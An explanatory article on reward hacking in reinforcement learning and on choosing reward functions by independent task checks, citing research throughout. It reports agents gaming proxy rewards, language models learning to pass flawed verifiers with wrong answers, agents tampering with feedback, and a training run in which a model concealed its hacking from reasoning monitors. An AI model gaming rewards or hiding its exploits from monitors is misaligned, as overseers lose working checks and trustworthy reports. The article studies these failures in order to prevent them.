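# Choosing reward functions by independent task checks to prevent reward hacking

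## What are proxy rewards, and how do agents exploit them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers have used this method to train simulated robots to walk and programs to play video games. AI developers also use it to train language models, where the action is the model's response.

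Designers have to express an agent's goal as a number, called the reward, and this often goes wrong. A reward that states the goal exactly tends to be hard to learn from, so designers substitute an easier one, called a proxy. The agent may then find a way to raise the proxy without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to write several candidate rewards, train an agent on each, and keep the reward whose agent does best on a separate check of the task. Whether this works depends on how rewards go wrong, and a toy problem can show most of that.

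### States, actions and returns

The standard set-up, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays it out, runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (its position, say), takes an action $a$, lands in a new state $s'$ and receives a reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action given the state. One run from start to end is an episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

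$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting it sooner. With $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose an agent in a long corridor of cells moves one cell forward or back at each step and has 20 steps to reach a goal 13 cells ahead. The task reward, which measures whether (or how well) the agent did the intended task, is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. This reward is correct but sparse. An untrained agent that moves at random will reach the goal in roughly one episode out of 390. The other episodes all score zero, so the training algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. Larger problems can be far worse. Wiewiora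 (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates are too pessimistic may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once.

A proxy reward is any reward that stands in for the intended goal during training. Very often it is a shaping reward, which gives frequent feedback on progress, either in addition to the task reward or in place of it. Designers write these rewards with little method. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error.

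### The checkpoint cell

Suppose the designer of the corridor makes the first cell ahead of the start a checkpoint and gives the agent a reward of 1 every time it enters that cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The randomly moving agent now receives some reward in more than four out of five episodes, so the reward is no longer sparse.

An agent that walks straight to the goal passes the checkpoint once and earns 1 + 5 = 6. An agent that repeatedly steps into and out of the checkpoint cell for all 20 steps enters it ten times and earns 10. An agent that loops for a while and then finishes earns at most 4 + 5 = 9, because the goal is twelve steps beyond the checkpoint and the agent must leave after its fourth entry to reach it in time. Never finishing is therefore the best policy under this proxy, and a better training algorithm is more likely to find it.

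Whether the agent completes the task depends on the layout. If the goal were only three steps past the checkpoint, the highest-reward policy would enter the checkpoint nine times and then reach the goal on the last possible step, for a total reward of 14. It would waste steps but complete the task. The same flawed bonus can make an agent fail one task and only delay it on another, so it is hard to judge a reward function by reading it.

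A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a result fulfils the task. It can be a program, a test suite, a measurement in a simulator, or another model acting as judge. In the corridor example, it can be a single line of code that checks whether the agent reached the goal. This verifier gives the walking agent 1 and the looping agent 0, whereas the proxy scores the looping agent higher.

Real agents have done almost exactly this. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that rewards hitting targets along the course rather than progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and didn't finish the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players. In lecture slides on reward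 shaping, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on an older case from 1998, in which they rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and the bicycle circled the starting point. Agents can also exploit a reward without going in circles. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

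Booth and colleagues have evidence that even experts routinely write flawed rewards. They asked 30 practitioners to write a reward for a small gridworld in which the agent must keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward departed significantly from the task they had in mind. The study's explanation, which also fits the corridor example, is that people tend to judge each state and action on its own merits (entering the checkpoint is good, so it gets a point), while the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards.

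A score can be used to train a policy, to choose among existing policies, or to report how good the chosen one is. These uses put very different amounts of optimization pressure on the score. Training searches through thousands of episodes for anything that raises it. Selection only picks from a handful of finished policies, and reporting adds no pressure as long as nobody changes the choice afterwards. Yet the training reward often doubles as the measure of success, as Booth and colleagues point out. In the corridor example, a designer who used it this way would report a return of 10 and believe the agent had mastered the task. A held-out verifier avoids this because it supplies no training reward and is used only to compare policies, rewards, or versions of one policy saved at different points in training. Practitioners also call these saved versions checkpoints, but they are unrelated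 to the checkpoints in the corridor.

### Potential-based shaping

The entry bonus goes wrong because it pays for going in and charges nothing for going out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general repair. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

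$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be 1 in the checkpoint cell and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 1$. Entering the cell gives a reward of 1 − 0 = 1, and leaving it gives 0 − 1 = −1. Ten entries and ten exits add up to 0, so the exploit no longer works.

| Policy | Return with entry bonus | Return with potential-based shaping | Verifier: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
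| Walks straight to the goal | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Enters the cell four times, then finishes | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Loops for all 20 steps | 10 | 0 | 0 |

This holds for any choice of numbers. Over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the shaping rewards add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, whatever route the agent takes. With $\gamma$ below 1, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting term is the same for every policy, but the final term can still favor some policies over others. If the episode had lasted 19 steps, the looping agent would have entered the cell ten times and left it nine times, ending inside it with one extra point. This is why *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires every terminal state to have zero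 potential when episodes have finite length.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. Klassen explains that if $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted term does not depend on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. Conversely, Ng and colleagues showed that without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward can make a wrong policy optimal, unless it only rescales the original reward.

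The guarantee covers the optimal policy but not the speed of learning. The one-cell potential above is a poor guide because it takes a point from the agent for leaving the checkpoint in the direction of the goal. A potential that keeps rising along the way works better. In one of their grid worlds, where a move succeeded about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the reward still to come. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials of this sort can shorten learning substantially. Shaping also cannot fix a flaw in the underlying reward. If the designer rewards the agent for raising the bottom face of the red block, potential-based shaping will preserve the policy that flips the block.

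Most practical shaping rewards are not potential-based. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, observe that most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping, which rewards an agent for being in a good state rather than for moving to a better one. They trained a simulated humanoid to run with a baseline reward alone, with direct shaping added, and with the same shaping terms in potential-based form, ten times each. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but its results varied about half as much between runs and were much less sensitive to how heavily the terms were weighted. With direct shaping, the agents quickly maxed out the shaping terms and ended slightly below the baseline agents on the baseline reward. But the baseline agents ran with their legs turned inward, which both kinds of shaping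 corrected, so the baseline reward was an incomplete measure of good running. The theorem did not strictly apply even to the potential-based version, because Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount inside the shaping formula and gave up exact invariance by setting it to 1 there while keeping 0.99 elsewhere.

### When is a proxy hackable?

If designers are going to use unsafe proxies anyway, it would help to know which ones can be exploited. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

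$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. This happens in the corridor, where switching from walking to looping raises the proxy reward from 6 to 10 and lowers the task reward from 1 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward. If it rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than one that cleans the other two rooms, but a lower true reward. Leaving part of the task out of the proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but rarely. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all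 policies identically or one of them is constant. Roughly, this is because a randomising policy can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction, and unless both rewards value every such shift the same way, some shift raises one and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

Nearly every proxy is hackable by this standard, which limits what a designer can learn from the label. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that no training run would find, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a less strict test. It starts from a reference policy, some existing way of behaving, and requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking then means that the policy that is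 optimal for the proxy $\tilde r$ does worse on the true reward $r$ than the reference policy did, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is closer to what a practitioner worries about, which is whether training made things worse.

### Does a more capable agent exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the classic experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated settings (road traffic, an epidemic response, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing network size. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents optimized the proxy more strongly, and in four of those five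 it fell suddenly.

In the traffic case, the true reward falls suddenly as the network gets larger. Cars are merging onto a highway, and the true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed instead. Small networks learn to merge with little disruption. Above a certain size, the network learns to stop its car on the ramp permanently. The many cars already on the highway no longer slow down, so average speed rises, but the stopped car never reaches its destination. The results for smaller networks gave little warning of this change. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped in most cases either, because Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the two were strongly positively correlated.

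The count of five depends partly on a choice of objective that one can reasonably dispute. In the glucose setting, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, so an agent that kept the patient safer by giving more insulin was counted as misaligned.

Later work on language models has complicated the trend. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features and withheld tests that combine those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Weaker models failed more of the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on them than on the visible ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, though the rate was still 11.9% in its most favourable setting. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found trends that differ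 between developers.

These findings are probably more compatible than they seem. In the traffic case, an unintended behaviour earns the highest proxy score, so a stronger optimiser adopts it. In SpecBench, a correct program also gets full marks on the visible tests, and a stronger model is more able to write one. Greater capability helps when honest work can earn the highest proxy score and hurts when only an exploit can. A designer usually does not know in advance which situation applies.

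### Selecting by a separate check

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theory that a learned reward should be used to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and that the policy should be validated before it is deployed. Selection by task checks applies the same step to several rewards at once. The designer assembles a candidate pool, which is a finite set of reward functions, trains a policy on each, tests every policy with a held-out verifier, and keeps the reward whose policy does best. Suppose the candidates are the entry bonus and the potential-based version, and training finds the best policy for each. The corridor verifier then returns 0 for the entry bonus and 1 for the potential-based version, so the designer keeps the latter without needing to notice the loop. The check can be sparse because no agent has to learn from it. A pass or fail result is enough to tell two finished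 policies apart, even though it would be too sparse to train an agent that succeeds once in 390 tries.

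## Why must the check be independent of the reward used in training?

If the corridor designer chose between the two rewards by comparing their agents' training scores, the designer would keep the entry bonus, because its agent scored 10 and the other agent scored 5. The goal check leads to the opposite choice because it is independent of the training reward. But independence can mean three things, and a check can be independent in one sense and still be useless.

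### Three senses of independence

The check should provide information about the task that the training reward lacks. Its errors should differ from the reward's, so that it rejects wrong results that the reward accepts. The policy should not be able to alter the check or train on it.

A small programming task shows how these properties come apart. Suppose a language model must write a program that returns the larger of two numbers. The training reward is 1 if the program returns 5 for the pair (3, 5) and 7 for the pair (2, 7). At least two wrong programs earn this reward. One is a lookup table that holds those two answers and returns 0 for every other pair. The other always returns the second number. The designer could check the results in several ways:

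| Check | Lookup table | Returns second number | Correct program | What the check lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) and (2, 7) again, on a locked machine | passes | passes | passes | New information |
| (4, 9) and (1, 6), on a locked machine | fails | passes | passes | Separate errors |
| (8, 2), with the answer in a file the program can edit | fails | fails | passes | Protection from the policy |
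| (8, 2), on a locked machine | fails | fails | passes | Nothing, for these programs |

The check with (4, 9) and (1, 6) is the easiest to trust by mistake. The policy has never seen these pairs, so they expose the lookup table. But the larger number again comes second, as it did in training, so the check and the reward accept the same wrong program. Keeping tests out of training, which is standard practice in machine learning, prevents the policy from memorizing their answers but doesn't fix this shared error.

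The check with the editable file catches both wrong programs in the table, but a program that overwrote the stored answer would pass it. If the designer added (8, 2) to the training reward, a lookup table could pass even the locked version by storing three answers instead of two.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out what happens when training relies on a single imperfect check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with rewards from an automatic check, or verifier, such as a test suite. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't.

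Their analysis sorts the model's possible responses into correct responses $G$, accepted errors $H$ (wrong responses that the verifier passes) and rejected responses $N$. The acceptance $p$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. The hacked share $q$ is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The probabilities of a correct response and of an accepted error are then

$$p_G = p(1-q), \qquad p_H = pq.$$

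Training maximises $p$, which does not depend on how the accepted responses divide between $G$ and $H$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong. Correctness therefore falls when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises and correctness falls between two points in training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. Their proof treats training as a gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises $p$ fastest.

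For example, let the acceptance rate $p$ be 0.80 and the hacked share $q$ be 0.25, so that 60% of responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 0.84, the designer sees the same increase in reward whether correctness improves to 61.3% because the hacked share rose to only 0.27, or drops to 58.8% because it rose to 0.30.

Whether the hacked share grows depends on two quantities. Let $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, which rises exactly when $q$ rises, and let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of each group's log-probability, that is, the directions of parameter change that make each group more likely. Then

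$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

Hack bias arises because accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to their share. It is never negative and grows with that share. Leakage arises when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if a verifier checks only the last line of an answer, learning to write a clear last line may help a guesser more than a careful solver. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it opposes hack bias and may outweigh it.

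The simplest case has one prompt, one response in each group, and a separate parameter for each response. The formula then reduces to $\dot z = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. The hacked share grows whenever the accepted error is more likely than the correct response, even though both earn the same reward.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulated one-step decision problem where acceptance started at two thirds. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also held the share at 30% and varied only the features of the rejected responses, which produced initial leakages of +1, −1 and −3, compared with an initial hack bias of 1.2. Correctness fell early at +1, fell later at −1 and kept rising at −3. A designer who knew the share of accepted responses that were wrong therefore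 could not predict from it how correctness would change.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

The designer normally sees $p$ but not $q$. Moya and colleagues prove that the designer cannot rely on accepted errors leaving a trace in the training data, such as an odd pattern in the gradients. They compare a world in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier, initial policy, prompts and random draws are the same in both.

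At the first step, the model receives the same prompt in both worlds and produces the same response. The verifier returns the same reward, so the training algorithm makes the same update. The second step therefore starts from the same policy, and the same argument applies to every later step. Training never uses the actual correctness of a response, so the complete record of prompts, responses, rewards, gradients and parameters is identical in the two worlds. A monitor that uses only this record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second. If the monitor makes random choices, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

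In the programming task, training on (3, 5) and (2, 7) runs identically whether the designer wants the larger number or the second number. The logs would be the same either way, so no one can tell from them which program is wrong.

Knowing that accepted errors exist doesn't help much. Moya and colleagues take one possible labelling of the accepted responses and swap "correct" and "wrong" throughout. Both labellings fit the record, so for any accepted response a monitor is wrong at least half the time under one of them. An adjustment to training that uses only the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, because an update that removes errors under one labelling removes correct responses under the other. The same is true of the common penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it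 moves towards correct responses.

These results concern guarantees across every definition of correctness consistent with the verifier, and in that sense they are nearly true by definition. A programmer who reads the code "return the second number" will notice the fault at once because they know what "larger" means, and they did not learn that from the verifier. A monitor can also work well on a particular task if it has some knowledge from outside the verifier.

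A designer who chooses among ten candidate rewards by comparing only their training curves learns nothing about the intended task beyond what those rewards already capture. Adding a second verifier helps only where it disagrees with the first, because when both accept a response, the record is the same whether the response is right or wrong.

### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues then tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open-weight language model. Each prompt gives six digits to convert and a rule for replacing each 1 and 2 with a pair of digits, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12. This rule converts 122112 to 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also contains a hint, a 12-digit string whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one mistake. A model that copies the hint produces an accepted error.

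The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of demonstrations: 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}}$$

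Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the verifier accepts six of eight responses, each accepted response scores about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. The algorithm makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the verifier accepts both a correct solution and a copied hint in the same group, they get the same score. If all eight responses earn the same reward, all the scores are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

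| | Before GRPO | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance $p$ | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct responses $p_G$ | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share $q$ | 56.2% | 97.8% |

These are averages on test prompts, and the changes went in the same direction in all five training runs. With a second starting mixture, acceptance also rose, from 80.5% to 98.8%, while correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The remedy is to audit accepted responses to find out whether they are correct. From the audits, the researchers estimated the direction of parameter change that makes accepted errors more likely. They removed the part of that direction that would also change acceptance, then moved the parameters opposite to what remained. Since acceptance keeps growing as before, any fall in accepted errors becomes a gain in correct responses. The model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted response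 and 95.2% when they audited a quarter, which cut the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72.

The correctness labels seem to matter more than the particular correction. A simpler version, without the step that protects acceptance, finished slightly higher than the more complex one, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much. The more complex version was mainly faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

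The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is, since the prompt revealed the exploit and the demonstrations taught the model to use it. In ordinary RLVR, the outcome depends largely on whether the policy can find the verifier's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier noise, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

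The theory also assumes that the verifier has no false negatives, meaning that it accepts every correct response, and that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed during training. Real projects often break the second assumption by adding tests along the way. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness still includes them, so it can fall even while accepted errors fall. The impossibility results still hold with false negatives, which only add to the possible definitions of correctness, but the guarantees for the correction may not.

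The correction also assumes that the audits are accurate, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), researchers examined 2,821 programs that a training test suite had rewarded and a stricter suite had rejected. As they refined their written criteria, the share they judged truly wrong fell from 69% to 48%. The other rejections had different causes, such as stricter tests that rejected correct code. Such errors are especially risky when the audits feed back into training, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

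### Checks that share the reward's errors

If the check and the reward both make mistakes, the overlap between their mistakes matters as much as the number. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

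$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

If the training reward accepts 10% of false claims, the held-out check accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, then only 0.5% of false claims pass both. The check therefore catches 95% of the false claims that the reward accepts. If their errors overlap completely, 5% of false claims pass both, and the check catches only half of those the reward accepts.

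Even these figures may be too optimistic after training, because training can concentrate a policy's errors on one trick that earns reward. The check will then catch either nearly all of those errors or nearly none. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring shared errors on responses that the optimised model can produce. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

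Using a checker from a different developer may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged a fixed set of true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates.

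A more accurate checker makes fewer errors, but the training reward may share a larger fraction of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends changing the procedure instead, by making a judge model commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's. If a checker and a reward share errors, the check can lead to choosing the worse of two rewards. An ensemble of rewards cannot correct an error that all its members make.

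### Corrupted rewards and decoupled feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already found a limit similar to the one in the RLVR proof, for agents whose reward signal may be faulty. They distinguish a state's true reward from the reward the agent observes there. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is faulty and the shower reward is correct.

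Everitt and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can avoid this problem. For every possible world, they construct a mirror world in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same thing. Over $t$ steps, the true rewards that a policy collects in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. Any policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall against a policy that knows the true reward) is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. Moya and colleagues use nearly the same construction when they swap the labels on accepted responses.

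Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if the number of corrupt states is limited and the agent treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a corrupt state inflates its own reward, no other state gives the agent evidence that the reward is wrong.

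Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose rooms A and B are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts the readings taken inside it. An ordinary agent, which can read only the room it is in, observes 0 in A and 1 in B. The true values could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) if B distorts its reading or (1, 1) if A does. A decoupled agent can read the values of both rooms from either room. If it reads (0, 1) in both, those must be the true values, because any other values would require both rooms to distort their readings.

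More generally, if at most $k$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward when it can observe that reward either from a state certain to be uncorrupted or from more than $2k$ different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. The first case resembles a held-out verifier on a locked machine. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who evaluates situations while the robot is back in the lab. Both cases assume that the fault depends on where the agent is when it takes the reading. If every source gives the same wrong reward for the shower, adding more sources will not correct the error.

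When there is no second source to check the reward against, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues tested an agent that picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Their grid had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four good tiles worth 0.9 each. A standard learning algorithm stayed on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01. The randomising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. But with only one good tile, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, so this protection depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.

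*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) turns decoupling into a training method for agents that can tamper with their feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose the action it carries out presses a button that adds 10 points to every rating. The extra points go to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average they do not reinforce pressing the button. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The method's guarantee against reinforcing tampering requires that tampering raise all ratings equally, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering do not.

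A policy can also weaken a check without tampering with it, if training rewards the policy for passing. AI developers often look for reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

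## How are candidate rewards chosen by task performance?

Choosing a reward by task performance means running one search inside another. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a candidate reward $f$. The outer loop scores that policy on the task reward and uses the score to decide which candidate to keep or try next. If $\pi^f$ is the policy that training produces from $f$, $J$ is the expected return under the task reward, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the candidate pool, the outer loop looks for

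$$f^* = \arg\max_{f\in\mathcal{R}} J(\pi^f).$$

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formulated this as the optimal reward problem in 2009, and researchers still build on their definition. Because $\pi^f$ is the policy that training actually reaches, the best reward to train on can differ from the task reward. Suppose the corridor designer can run only 200 training episodes. Random behaviour succeeds in about one episode in 390, so an agent that gets only the task reward has a 60% chance of never receiving any reward. Shaping the reward with a potential that rises towards the goal leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but the outer loop will usually select the shaped reward because its agent learns the task in time.

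### Tuning reward weights

In the simplest candidate pool, every reward has the same formula with different weights. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, searched such pools while also tuning the training algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters, such as its learning rate and discount factor.

The researchers tuned the reward and the hyperparameters together because the best reward weights can depend on the hyperparameters. In LunarLander, a simulated probe must land quickly on a platform, and its reward includes weighted terms for distance, speed and tilt. The researchers paired one reward weight with one hyperparameter at a time, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents on every combination. The best weight for distance changed greatly with the hyperparameters, while the best weight for tilt barely changed.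 The best reward under one training set-up can therefore be worse than others under a different set-up, so an outer loop finds the best reward only for a particular algorithm and its settings.

For the full search, they used an existing optimiser called DEHB. It trains many configurations for a ninth of the usual number of steps, gives the promising ones a third, and trains the best of those in full. One search with soft actor-critic, a common training algorithm, cost as much as 80 full training runs. The researchers then retrained each winning configuration ten times, with these median results:

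| Task and score | Default settings | Reward weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing time (lower is better) | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Humanoid, distance walked | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, dirt removed from a table (maximum 142) | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Joint tuning helped most on Humanoid. On LunarLander it only matched tuning the reward weights alone, but the designer would not have known in advance that tuning the weights alone would do as well.

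The outer score can also include goals that are awkward to express as a reward for each step. In a second set of searches, Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the task score across episodes from its average to penalize erratic policies. On Humanoid, the standard deviation fell from 12% of the average distance to 1%, and the average distance rose slightly to 6,103.

### Eureka: a language model writes the candidates

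A search over weights can only rebalance terms that a designer has already written. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, removed this limit by having a language model, GPT-4, write the rewards as computer code. Their system, Eureka, works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives the relevant parts of the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
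3. A task score, which the researchers call the fitness function, rates the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. Eureka lists how the task score and each component of that reward changed during training. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 revised rewards for the next round.

A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 rewards for each task. When the feedback in step 4 included only the task score, without the values of the reward's components, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 rewards at once also worked less well than writing 16 and then revising the best.

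Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, including walking machines and pairs of human-like hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported figure seems to count ties as wins.

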